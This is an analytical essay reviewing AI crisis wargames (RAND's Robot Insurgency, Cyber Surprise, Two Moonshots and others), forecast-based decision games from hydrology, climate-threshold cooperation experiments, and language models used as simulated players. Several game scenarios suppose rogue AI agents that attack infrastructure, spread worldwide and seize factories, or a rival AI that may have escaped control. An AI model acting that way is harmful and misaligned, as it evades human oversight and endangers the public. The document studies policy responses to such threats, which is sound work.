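RAND ran a game called Robot Insurgency four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a two-hour game for 10 to 16 people, who need no preparation. They play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in emergencies. Each player speaks for an office but doesn't have to imitate the person who holds it. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting.

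An expert begins by briefing the players on the scenario. A cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players question the expert, discuss their goals, consider options from their imaginary staffs and recommend a response to the president.

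The second turn takes place a week later in the story. Investigators have confirmed that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, and they don't communicate with anyone. The players make a new recommendation, and then the facilitator asks what they now think of their first one. In some games the players also work backwards from the crisis to identify what the government could have done to prevent it.

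Notetakers record the discussion. RAND's analysts then compare the notes from all the runs, looking for the judgements that players' advice depended on, the capabilities they wanted and the playbooks they lacked. A playbook is a plan written in advance for a particular kind of crisis.

In Robot Insurgency, the players' advice depended mostly on who they thought had attacked. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they might want China in an international coalition. If they blamed an AI agent, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so players in all four games wanted the government to be able to identify attackers faster. Meanwhile, they looked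 for measures that would help no matter who was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attack might have compromised.

The briefing gave no probabilities for the suspects. An invented example shows how one might have helped. Suppose that mobilising against China scores 10 if China attacked and −20 if AI agents did, that cooperating with China scores −10 and 10, and that strengthening defences while waiting scores 3 in both cases. If *q* is the chance that China was responsible, the expected scores are

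mobilise: 10*q* − 20(1 − *q*) = 30*q* − 20

cooperate: −10*q* + 10(1 − *q*) = 10 − 20*q*.

Cooperating is best when *q* is below 35%, mobilising is best above about 77%, and strengthening defences is best in between. When *q* is 50%, learning the truth would raise the expected score from 3 to 10, so the players had good reason to want faster identification. But they would not need certainty to choose, since an estimate of 80% from an intelligence agency would be enough to favour mobilising.

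In the second turn, players wanted to strike back at the AI agents but didn't know how. Their suggestions ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They also asked for backup systems for finance, food and health care, and for a private channel to discuss rogue AI with China. In the two games where players discussed the public's role, some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

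### Acting against a rival before it is too late

In a related RAND game, Cyber Surprise, the rival has a new AI system but the players don't know how good it is. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article about RAND's report, describes six sessions in 2025. The players were RAND analysts, outside experts and, in some sessions, former senior national security officials. They again played the Principals Committee.

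The story begins when American intelligence learns that China has built LING MAO, an AI system that writes, analyses and repairs software. The system is fixing weaknesses in Chinese networks faster than anyone has before, and American spies are starting to lose access they have had for years. Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturers, banks and telecommunications firms. Others hit Taiwan as a large typhoon approaches. The evidence points to Beijing but doesn't show whether the Chinese government ordered the attacks, its AI escaped control, or someone else took advantage of the confusion.

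Many players wanted to escalate. They proposed sabotaging LING MAO or using the remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared, and some raised the possibility of stealing the model. Several called the choice "use it or lose it". They feared a lasting change in the balance of power more than a temporary setback, and some thought this justified risking retaliation.

Yet the players had little of the information they thought they needed for such a decision. They didn't know what LING MAO could do, how close American models were to matching it, or who was behind the attacks. They also lacked playbooks for protecting infrastructure, limiting economic damage and coordinating with allies.

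The players may have acted aggressively because of how RAND designed the crisis. In the earlier power grid example, waiting for better information was worthwhile unless delay made the measure much less effective. In Cyber Surprise, the United States was losing its access, so delay could make the measure impossible. Even normally cautious players had a reason to act quickly if they valued that access. RAND could test this by telling some groups that the access would last another year. It could also tell some groups that human hackers had carried out the attacks, to see whether players were responding to AI or would have escalated in any serious crisis with China.

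### Deciding before anyone claims to have AGI

Two Moonshots, a game RAND ran six times, is closer to the situation of an official reading a forecast. In Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, the players first hear that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI, which nobody has yet achieved, within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announces that its model has passed a performance threshold that the company considers AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

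The players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures. They often suggested more investment, looser energy regulation or access to sensitive government data for AI companies. Players who worried more about the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China.

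This is another reason officials need to know a forecast's resolution criteria. Two players could agree that the company had passed its threshold and still disagree about whether anything important had happened. The company also had a reason to choose a definition that was easy to meet, since it was asking for public support. Predd and colleagues report that players wanted the government to be able to check such technical claims itself.

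But the Chinese plan is a target, not a probabilistic forecast. A government may announce a 12-month target because it expects to succeed, wants to hurry its engineers or wants to frighten a rival, so the players had to estimate the plan's chance of success themselves. RAND could ask each player for this estimate before the discussion and check whether those who gave higher estimates recommended stronger action.

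### Pandemics, unrest and unemployment

RAND has played other scenarios in which AI has already caused serious harm. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) reports on ten games with 119 participants, including senior government officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, a virus designed with AI is accidentally released and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players disagreed about whether AI merely helps people who could already make biological weapons or changes the threat completely, and about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them. Their highest priority was better surveillance to detect outbreaks early, which would also help against a natural pandemic.

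In the games behind RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, China exploits Americans' anger about AI safety and lost jobs, first with an influence campaign and later with physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players, who were former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers, struggled to tell real protest from foreign interference quickly enough to respond. They also noticed that state and local officials might face the campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies.

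RAND says players in its game found that hostile messages succeed because people already distrust the government and AI companies, not because the messages are convincing. The game is poor evidence for this explanation, though it may be true, because the designers had already decided that the messages would stir up unrest. The players could only suggest reasons why. Testing the explanation would require showing such messages to people with different levels of trust.

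The economic games raise a similar problem, because the players' warnings describe what would follow if AI displaced workers very quickly but don't show that this is likely. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* reports on games whose players came from America, Europe and Asia, and included think tank researchers, AI policy specialists, former officials, and leaders from business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could eliminate whole categories of jobs faster than retraining schemes and unemployment systems could respond. They also expected income tax revenue to fall just as demand for public spending rose, and worried that a few AI companies could become powerful enough to resist governments.

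Even so, RAND offers a useful answer to slow legislation. It suggests that governments monitor the labour market in real time and authorise emergency spending in advance, to be released when job losses pass a threshold. Someone would still have to choose the threshold and decide how to tell jobs lost to AI from jobs lost in an ordinary recession.

RAND has also combined results from games about losing control of AI, and RAND has done the same for games with a European setting or location. The sets overlap, so their sizes do not show how many separate games RAND ran:

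| Set | Games | When | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 26 | June 2025 to February 2026 | Business and Civil Society, Cyber Surprise, European Energy, Geopolitics of Energy on the Korean Peninsula, Remote Control |
| Economic disruption | 26 | April 2025 to May 2026 | Economic Crisis, Business and Civil Society |
| Europe | 17 | October 2025 to February 2026 | Games in Europe or with European scenarios |
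| Societal conflict | 7 | June 2025 to April 2026 | Societal Warfare |

The counts add up to 76 games, but some games may be counted more than once, and there may have been as few as 37. Up to 22 of the 26 loss-of-control games could have used the Business and Civil Society scenario and so also appear in the economic set, assuming RAND played each of the five loss-of-control scenarios at least once. All 17 European games could also belong to one of those two sets, and the six Cyber Surprise sessions may be among the loss-of-control games. A finding that appears in several of RAND's reports may therefore come partly from the same conversations.

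### Exercises with serving officials

Many players in these games no longer work in government or never did. Three European exercises offer better evidence about current officials. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes these exercises, in which groups of 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe ran the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, and based them on the *International AI Safety Report*.

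In the story, criminals use an AI model called FlowGPT to carry out many cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded its developer, so acting against the company would mean admitting a mistake and damaging a national champion. In the second turn, another developer releases an equally capable model that has few safeguards and that anyone can download, so pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer solves the problem.

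The officials spent much of their time debating whether the attacks were a national crisis or a routine problem for the cybersecurity agencies. They wanted their governments to agree beforehand on thresholds for escalation. This is practical support for capability triggers, since experienced officials in three countries found it hard to agree on a threshold during a crisis. But they wanted thresholds based on the pace and scale of attacks, which a government could use without knowing exactly what the model could do, though only after the harm had begun.

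The officials also had no independent way to measure FlowGPT's risks, so they had to rely on its developer's assessment. An official in that position couldn't apply a capability trigger even if the government had one. The officials suggested using public funding and procurement as leverage to get more information from developers.

Such an exercise may affect a government more than a report does, because the people who discover that a plan is missing could write it themselves. Researchers could test this by checking a year later whether any of the three governments had adopted escalation thresholds, and whether officials credited the exercise.

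In Canada, the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted an exercise with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* is based on this full day of discussion in spring 2025 among people from government, academia and business. A government that co-hosts an exercise shows more interest than one whose officials only attend, but neither has yet changed a decision.

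American legislators have also played crisis games. On 21 July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, ran a game for members of two House committees about a crisis over Taiwan in the summer of 2027. Defense One (2026) reported that the participants included the Republicans Michael McCaul, Michael Guest and Eli Crane and the Democrats Shri Thanedar and Pablo José Hernández, as well as committee staff. China was played by an AI agent that its designers had trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

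According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the legislators and the agent each divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and freight rail, and five involved AI, such as cargo-scheduling software. A side won a target if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent. The legislators spread their defences widely. The agent concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. Over the next two moves, it attacked whatever the legislators had left exposed, including the data that logistics software uses to route cargo.

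The legislators' losses don't show that they defended badly. Suppose each side had 30 tokens and the attacker moved after seeing the defences. If the defenders put three tokens on every target, the attacker could put six on each of five targets and win all five. If the defenders put all 30 on the ports, the attacker could put three on each of the other nine targets and win those. The defenders would lose fewer targets by spreading their tokens, though a government might prefer to protect the ports if they mattered most. To be sure of losing nothing, the defenders would need 28 tokens on every target, or 280 in total.

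The tokens forced the legislators to choose, while RAND's players could simply list the capabilities they wanted. But the legislators were deciding where to defend against attacks that were already coming, so the game didn't test how much they would spend to prepare for attacks that might never come. CSIS concluded that Congress should fund more games with AI opponents and test draft laws against them. CSIS designs such games, so it would be more persuasive to hear from the legislators whether the exercise would change their votes.

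### Games in which players build the technology

In *Intelligence Rising*, the players develop the dangerous AI themselves, whereas in most of RAND's crisis games it already exists. Academics have worked on the game since 2019, and Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes people playing it at a table with cards and dice. Each team represents the United States, China, Alphabet or Tencent, according to the briefing slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*. In each round, the teams take actions and negotiate. They can also make secret moves, so a team may not know how far its rivals have got.

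Facilitators who had overseen 43 games over four years published their lessons in 2025. Races to build AI destabilised the simulated world, and international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Companies' interests often conflicted with those of their governments. AI capabilities could also change fast enough to transform the situation within a game.

The 43 games show that people assigned to rival teams in a race often compete even when it is dangerous. The designers built the game to explore a race and asked players to act as those rivals might, so the results can't show how likely real governments and companies are to end up in that position. The facilitators also helped create the events they later interpreted, and because the game uses dice, the same choices could lead to a different ending in another game. Axios therefore overstated the evidence when it wrote that the simulations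 validate the fear that competition will lead to reckless use of unsafe AI.

RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game in which national leaders develop AGI and introduce it into their societies while dealing with economic, military and cultural problems. Tsunami explores how AGI might change relations between countries over time, whereas the Principals Committee games examine a single emergency. RAND presents lessons about how to design such games and how nations might behave.

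Both games could easily include forecasts. A team that had to invest in safety without knowing when a rival would reach AGI would face much the same decision as a real government. The designers could give that team a probabilistic forecast of that date and see whether the team invested differently.

### How far the results apply to real decisions

The advice players gave in Robot Insurgency doesn't show how high a forecast probability would have to be for them to act. They were deciding what to do after 26 people had died, whereas a minister reading a forecast has to decide whether to pay now for protection against something that may be decades away. Someone who supports shutting down dangerous robots after those deaths might still refuse to spend billions on a shutdown system when the chance of needing it is 5%.

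Smith and colleagues' players asked for secure communications, backup infrastructure, rapid analysis of AI models and much else, without having to choose between these and schools or hospitals. Their requests are a reasonable starting point for planners, but they show little about what officials would fund.

Repeating a game makes its results more reliable, but the gain depends more on the number of games than on the number of players. People in the same room influence one another, so a game with 12 players is closer to one observation than to 12. Players in all four Robot Insurgency games wanted attackers identified faster. If only 47% of such groups would normally ask for this, four out of four would still do so about 5% of the time, because 0.47⁴ is roughly 0.05. If 26 games had all agreed, the same calculation would give 89% instead of 47%. Both calculations assume that RAND chose the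 groups at random, and the groups may have agreed partly because they all heard the same briefing and considered the same options.

The mix of players also varied a great deal:

| Robot Insurgency players | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior government leaders | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
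| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of them were in the last game. Smith and colleagues count the two together, so the number still in office could be much smaller. Any difference between the last group's advice and that of the third, in which 11 of the 12 players were analysts, could have had causes other than the players' backgrounds, because RAND made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs.

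Former officials are better substitutes for serving officials than students are, because they know how such meetings work. But they no longer answer to a president or defend a department's budget. In the climate experiment, people who were negotiating for their countries may have moved less towards the forecast than other policymakers did, so former officials could be freer to change their minds than serving ones. They could also be more willing to recommend sabotage, since their country faces no real retaliation in a game.

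RAND's notetakers look for missing capabilities and playbooks, including ones that the players only imply, so nearly every game will produce a list of them. To balance this, the notetakers would need to record with equal care when players thought an existing plan was good enough. For the economic games, RAND used an internal AI tool to combine the notes and then had people check the results. This makes it practical to compare many games, but readers still depend on RAND's judgement of which remarks mattered.

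The designers would answer that much of this criticism misses their purpose. Rich Girven, who leads the RAND games, describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". Smith and colleagues think the effects of AGI are too uncertain for the American government to handle mainly through laws passed in advance. They expect policy to develop through a series of crises, so they use games to learn what officials will wish they had prepared. For that purpose, a varied group of players is more useful than a representative one, because a Treasury official and a cyber specialist will notice different problems.

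The games can be useful for finding gaps in government planning. If one player asks who has the authority to shut down a private data centre, the question is useful even if no other group would have thought of it. A government lawyer can then look up the answer, which doesn't depend on how many games RAND played. This check is necessary because players who say the government has no plan may be unaware of one that exists. The claim deserves more weight when serving officials make it, as they did in the European exercises.

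But finding gaps doesn't justify conclusions about behaviour, such as that American leaders would escalate against a Chinese AI system. It also doesn't show which gap to fill first, because that depends partly on how likely each crisis is. Smith and colleagues accept that they need many more runs of a scenario before they can judge which policies are best. They also suggest running Robot Insurgency again with players who can identify the attacker quickly. If RAND randomly gave only some groups that ability, comparing the groups' advice would show how much it mattered.

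## Games and elicitation exercises that vary the forecast

Game designers can measure how a forecast affects players' advice by changing the forecast and keeping the decision the same. They can't measure this if every group hears the same briefing. The results can show how high a probability must be before players pay for protection, how much they would pay for a better forecast, and how poor a forecast can be before it stops helping. Hydrologists have run such games for over a decade, though mostly with people from their own field.

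### Flood and water games

*Do probabilistic forecasts lead to better decisions?* (Ramos, van Andel and Pappenberger, 2013) describes a 15-minute flood game run at a conference and analyses the answers of 98 players, most of them researchers and professionals in hydrological forecasting. Each player started with 30,000 tokens and controlled a gate that could divert a river onto farmland to save a town. Opening the gate cost 2,000 tokens to compensate the farmers. If the gate stayed closed and the river rose above 3.9 metres, the town flooded and the player paid 7,000 tokens.

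Players first made six decisions with a full forecast, which gave the expected water level, a margin of error and the chance of a flood. They then faced the same six cases in a different order, without being told the chance of a flood. In four of these they saw only the expected level, and in the other two (the 3.89 and 3.94 metre cases) they also saw the margin of error.

Opening the gate is the better bet when the chance of a flood is above 2,000/7,000, or 29%.

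| Expected level (metres) | Chance of a flood | Opened the gate when shown the chance | Opened the gate when not shown it | Did it flood? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.81 | 10% | 6% | 83% | No |
| 3.89 | 48% | 79% | 86% | No |
| 3.71 | 13% | 7% | 62% | No |
| 3.52 | 24% | About 44% | 10% | No |
| 3.58 | 20% | 24% | 12% | Yes |
| 3.94 | 53% | At least 71% | At least 86% | Yes |

With the full forecast, the majority made the better bet in all six cases. Without it, most players went by the expected level and opened the gate in two cases where the chance of a flood was only 10% or 13%. Players finished this second game with 3,000 fewer tokens on average than the first, and 72 of the 98 did worse. Even if floods had happened exactly as often as the forecasts implied, the majority's choices would still have cost more without the full forecast, about 11,100 tokens on average compared with 8,600 with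 it.

Ramos and colleagues counted a decision as optimal if it turned out well, so by their count the majority was right in only four cases even with the full forecast. But a player who kept the gate closed at a 20% chance and lost had still made a good bet. Likewise, an official who declines an expensive precaution against an AI milestone with a 5% chance may have made the right decision even if the milestone then arrives.

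The order of the games probably exaggerated the effect of the forecast. Everyone played with the full forecast first, and the second game opened with a flood. Of the 86 players who kept the gate closed during that flood, 72 opened it in the next case, where the share opening the gate rose from 6% to 83%. But fear of another flood can't explain why the share fell from 44% to 10% when the expected level was 3.52 metres. In that case, players who saw only the low expected level couldn't know that the forecast was very uncertain. Randomizing which version each player saw first would have separated the effect of the forecast from the effect of the order.

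*Willingness-to-pay for a probabilistic flood forecast* (Arnal, Ramos and colleagues, 2016) describes a game that tested how much players valued a forecast. The analysis used 129 worksheets from events in Vienna, Boulder and Bristol, where most players were academics. Each player had 20,000 tokens and protected a town on one of three rivers. Protection cost 2,000 tokens per case, and a flood without it cost 4,000. In the first round of five cases, the researchers randomly gave players forecasts that were unbiased, too high or too low. Players then made sealed bids for a forecast in the second round, knowing that only the highest 30% of bids would win one.

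The average bid was 4,566 tokens, about a third of what players had left. The buyers, whose new forecasts were all unbiased, spent 1.2 times the minimum needed to protect their towns, compared with 3.1 times for everyone else. Arnal and colleagues didn't choose the buyers at random, so the buyers might have been better players anyway. However, of the 59 people who played well in the first round but had no forecast in the second, 57 then played badly.

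Even so, the buyers paid about 1,000 tokens more than the forecasts saved them, and none of the six winners had bought one. The savings also depended on how badly people played without a forecast. One river flooded only once, in the second round, so never buying protection would have cost 4,000 tokens and perfect foresight 2,000. Players without a forecast spent at least 7,700 on average. A perfect forecast would therefore have saved them at least 5,700 on average, but would have saved only 2,000 for someone who never bought protection. A test of AI forecasts should likewise compare officials who see a forecast both with officials who don't and with a simple rule.

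The costs in this game also made the median forecast unusually useful. Protection was worth buying when the chance of a flood exceeded 2,000/4,000, or 50%, which is when the median forecast reached flood level. In the gate game the threshold was 29%, so the median would have been the wrong figure. An official whose threshold for an AI precaution is 20% would similarly need the date by which forecasters see a 20% chance of the milestone, not the median date.

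Some of Arnal and colleagues' players bought no protection when the median forecast clearly pointed to a flood but the river was still low. Werner, Averyt and Owen (2013) also found that people in a reservoir workshop used observed information as well as forecasts. Officials may likewise discount an AI forecast because today's systems seem unimpressive, so an experiment has to give all participants the same description of what AI can already do.

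Crochemore, Cantone and colleagues, in *How Does Seasonal Forecast Performance Influence Decision-Making?*, used a game to test how good a forecast has to be to influence decisions. The 367 players were mostly researchers, forecasters and consultants in water and energy. In the game, described in PrimeWater's *Call for Water*, players run a reservoir that must hold enough water for a town by 1 June. Between March and May, they see forecasts of the reservoir's level three months, two months and one month ahead. Each time, they can ask neighbours to secure the supply, sell surplus water or do nothing.

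The forecasts varied in reliability, the hydrologists' term for calibration, and in sharpness, the narrowness of the forecast range. In a second round, players could pay for forecasts that were always reliable and sharp. Crochemore and colleagues concluded that players needed a reliability of 60% to base decisions on a forecast at all, and a sharp forecast with a reliability above 70% to take informed risks. The LEAP experts' AGI forecast is not sharp, since its middle half runs from 2039 to 2065, and nobody can measure its reliability yet.

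Good forecasts don't guarantee good decisions when one choice affects the next. In Crochemore, Ramos and colleagues' *An Experiment on Risk-Based Decision-Making in Water Management Using Monthly Probabilistic Forecasts* (2016), players decided each month how much water to release from a reservoir. Only 20% finished without overfilling it or breaking the limits downstream. The successful players tended to look several months ahead and empty the reservoir gradually before the main inflow. Preparing for an AI milestone is more like this series of decisions than a single decision to open a gate, because a government has to hire and build over several years.

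### When the danger point is uncertain

In the water games, each player's result depended only on their own choices and the weather. Governments trying to avoid a shared AI disaster may also depend on one another, because one country's restraint achieves little if the rest carry on. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied this problem with groups of players who could each contribute towards preventing a catastrophe, which happened if the group's total fell below a threshold. Groups that knew the threshold nearly always contributed enough to avoid catastrophe, even when they were unsure how much damage it would do. Cooperation collapsed when they didn't know the threshold.

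Suppose that ten countries can each give up to 20 tokens, and each loses 30 if together they give fewer than 100. If nine countries give 10 each, the tenth does better to give 10 than to lose 30, so no country gains by giving less than its share. This is a coordination game, in which the countries mainly need to agree on who gives what. Barrett (2012) worked out the theory in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, writing that "nature herself enforces an agreement" when the threshold is known and the benefits of avoiding it are high enough. If each country in the example stood to lose 8 tokens instead of 30, none would give 10 to prevent the loss.

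Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 150. Within that range, each extra token lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. This saves the ten countries 3 tokens between them on average, so they would all be better off if everyone gave more. But the country that gives the token spends 1 and saves only 0.3 on average. Each country therefore prefers to leave the giving to others, which makes this a prisoners' dilemma. If every country follows its own interest, they all give nothing and the catastrophe is certain.

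Uncertainty about the damage doesn't have this effect. If the threshold is known to be 100 but the loss is equally likely to be 10 or 50, the tenth country still avoids an average loss of 30 by giving 10.

Reducing uncertainty about the threshold helps only if the remaining range is narrow enough. When the threshold could be anywhere in a range of *w* tokens, an extra token saves the giver 30/*w* on average, which is more than its cost only if *w* is below 30. Better science that narrowed the range from 100 tokens to 40 would change nothing, but narrowing it further to 20 would make cooperation worthwhile. Barrett and Dannenberg predicted such a dividing line in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, and players' behaviour in the laboratory changed sharply around it. Barrett told Climate Central that scientists can never reduce the uncertainty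 about the climate threshold to near zero.

In similar experiments, groups did particularly badly when they didn't know how likely each threshold was. They did better if members signalled early that they were willing to contribute. Groups with an uncertain threshold also tended to pledge less than they had proposed, and then to give less than they had pledged. An exercise that recorded only governments' promises would miss that shortfall.

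Mengesha and colleagues argue that disputes over capability thresholds could block joint action on AI as they have on climate. But governments can choose a capability trigger themselves, such as a score on an agreed test, so they can all know exactly when to act together. They would still need inspections or penalties to give each government a reason to comply, because passing the agreed score doesn't itself cause a disaster.

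### Asking for beliefs, thresholds and choices

A player who leaves the gate closed may think a flood is unlikely, or may expect one and accept the risk. Researchers can separate these explanations by asking for a belief ("What is the chance that AI will reach this milestone by 2030?") and an action threshold ("What is the lowest chance at which you would spend 2 billion on protection?") along with a choice. They can also ask for a choice in a vignette, a short invented case that states the forecast and the options.

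Suppose an official says they would adopt a protection if the probability of a milestone reached 10%, then rejects it after reading a forecast of 20%. If the official's own estimate is 5%, the choice is consistent with the threshold and the official doesn't trust the forecast. A better explanation of the forecast might change the decision. If the official believes the 20% forecast, the threshold they named isn't the one they use. They may have left out something that matters to them, such as the political damage from being wrong.

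Researchers can also infer a threshold from choices. In the gate game, 24% of players opened the gate when the chance of a flood was 20%, about 44% when it was 24%, and 79% when it was 48%. The typical player's threshold therefore seems to have been between 24% and 48%, which fits the 29% that the game's costs implied. The estimate is rough because the expected water level also differed between these cases. It may be best to ask officials for their threshold after they choose, because someone who has just said "10%" may choose protection at 20% to seem consistent.

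Beliefs often come from a group of experts, and the way the group meets can affect its answer. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a procedure for getting probabilities from a group without letting the most senior or talkative member decide them:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the question and the evidence alone. The expert then privately gives the lowest plausible probability, the highest plausible probability and a best guess. Giving the extremes first encourages experts to consider reasons on both sides before they settle on a figure.
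2. **Discuss.** A facilitator shows the group everyone's estimates without names. The experts compare their evidence and find out whether they understood the question in the same way. They don't have to agree.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately gives a new set of figures.
4. **Aggregate.** The facilitator combines the final figures mathematically, for example by averaging the best guesses.

Suppose four advisers first put the chance of a milestone at 10%, 15%, 20% and 60%, an average of about 26%. During discussion, they discover that the fourth adviser had counted models that companies use only internally, which the resolution criteria exclude. Their second estimates are 10%, 20%, 20% and 25%, an average of about 19%. The misunderstanding would have changed the recommendation for a measure with a 20% threshold.

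The protocol works better for beliefs than for action thresholds. An adviser who would act at a 5% probability and one who would act only at 40% may agree on all the facts but disagree about how much public money a life is worth. A minister should make that political choice, and averaging the two thresholds would hide it.

### Language models as players

Officials are hard to recruit, so researchers might use language models in their place. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) compared six models with groups of American students in four crisis simulations, which covered the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. Each student group played a country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action from lists of three to six options. The models got the same briefings and lists. In every crisis except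 the wildfire, the students then heard the results and chose again.

In the first round, the models picked the same action as the students 25% (Grok) to 54% (Gemini) of the time. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. Random choice among three to six options would match the students 17% to 33% of the time, so the second-round figures are no better than guessing.

Solopova and colleagues conclude that the models diverge from people as a crisis develops, but the wildfire simulation could explain much of the drop in agreement between rounds. The models agreed with the students most in that simulation, which had only a first round. It seems to account for 18 of the 63 first-round decisions. If Gemini had matched the students on all 18, it would have matched them on only 36% of the other first-round decisions, barely more than its 33% in the second round.

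The study also doesn't measure how often two groups of students would agree with each other. If a second group playing the same country would have matched the first only half the time, a model that matched it 54% of the time would be a very good substitute for the students. Even a perfect match with students wouldn't show that a model can stand in for serving officials.

Other researchers use models to simulate experts rather than players. In Ross and Ross (2026), *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, a single model simulated five experts who debated Germany's energy transition and had to reach a consensus on each point. The transcripts contain more than 250,000 words, so anyone can trace how the panel reached a figure. But the five simulated experts share the same training and are likely to share the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker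 evidence than agreement between five people. For the same reason, running a model 1,000 times isn't equivalent to asking 1,000 officials.

Language models are more useful for preparing a study. A researcher could give a draft vignette to several models, look for questions they interpret differently, and fix the wording before taking up officials' time. Mengesha and colleagues had a similar aim when they tried using models to rate government capabilities, as a step towards a larger survey of human experts.

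### A design for officials deciding on AI

The following study is an illustration with invented figures. Serving officials read about one milestone, an AI system that can break into a copy of the national power grid's control network without human help in at least eight of ten attempts. The government's AI institute runs the test, so everyone can agree on whether AI has passed it. If AI passes while the grid is unprotected, the country's expected loss is 40 billion.

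The researchers randomly tell officials that the chance of the milestone being reached is 5%, 20% or 50%, and that it will come, if at all, in one year or in four. A comparison group reads the same case with one of the two lead times but no probability, which makes eight versions in total. Every official then chooses one action from the same menu, knowing that they can't pay for another later.

| Action | Cost (billions) | Time needed | Share of the loss averted | Average gain at 5% | At 20% | At 50% |
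|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing new | 0 | None | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set up a response team | 0.4 | 3 months | 10% | −0.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Emergency upgrade | 6 | 9 months | 50% | −5 | −2 | 4 |
| Permanent upgrade | 2 | 2 years | 50% | −1 | 2 | 8 |

The gains assume that the measure is ready in time. With one year's notice, the permanent upgrade isn't ready, so it loses 2 billion. When the forecast is 5%, doing nothing new gives the highest average gain, whatever the lead time. With four years' notice, the permanent upgrade is best at 20% and 50%. With one year's notice, the response team is best at 20% and the emergency upgrade at 50%.

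Officials would give their own estimate of the chance before they saw the forecast and again after choosing an action. Finally, they would name the lowest chance at which they would pay for each measure. With these answers, the researchers could interpret the main patterns:

| What officials choose | What it probably means |
|---|---|
| The best action in each version | They use both the probability and the lead time |
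| More protection at higher probabilities, but often the permanent upgrade with one year left | They use the probability but overlook how long the measure takes |
| Different actions for one year and four years, but the same at 5% and 50% | They treat the forecast as a deadline and ignore its probability |
| The same actions at 5%, 20% and 50%, but different ones in the comparison group | Seeing a forecast affects them, but the figure doesn't |
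| The same actions in all eight versions | They decide on some other basis |
| Protection even at 5% | They think the chance is higher than 5%, or they would pay extra to avoid a large loss |
| Nothing new even at 50% | They distrust the forecast or the measures, or see more urgent uses for the money |

If an official paid for protection when the forecast was 5%, their second estimate and stated threshold would show whether they doubted the forecast or were paying extra to avoid a large loss.

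The study would need about 360 officials, with 45 in each of the eight versions. Researchers could then combine the two lead times and compare one probability with another, with 90 officials on each side. That would give them about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 30% and 50% of officials paying for protection. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser recruited a larger sample, 407 officials, at two military colleges. A sample of 360 would be too small to compare two single versions, such as a 20% probability with one year's notice and the same probability with four, unless the difference was larger.

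The officials would still be spending imaginary money. Researchers could get closer to a real decision by offering every participant a template for a funding request and the name of someone who could estimate the measure's cost, much as the Brazilian mayors received template letters. A few months later, the researchers could check how many officials in each group had used what they were offered.

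## How far findings from other fields apply to AI officials

Most of the officials whom researchers have studied were soldiers, diplomats, aid workers or health officers. Applying the results to AI officials assumes that the two groups think alike and face similar decisions. Researchers have tested whether officials respond like other people, but they haven't tested AI officials. Judging whether the decisions are similar requires comparing the fields.

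### Do officials respond like other people?

Political scientists sometimes run the same experiment on ordinary citizens and on political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, a 2022 meta-analysis by Joshua Kertzer, covers 162 such comparisons from 26 studies. For each one, Kertzer tested whether the experimental treatment changed elites' answers by a different amount from the public's. The difference was statistically significant in 39 comparisons (24%), but in only 19 (12%) after he corrected for the false positives expected from running so many tests.

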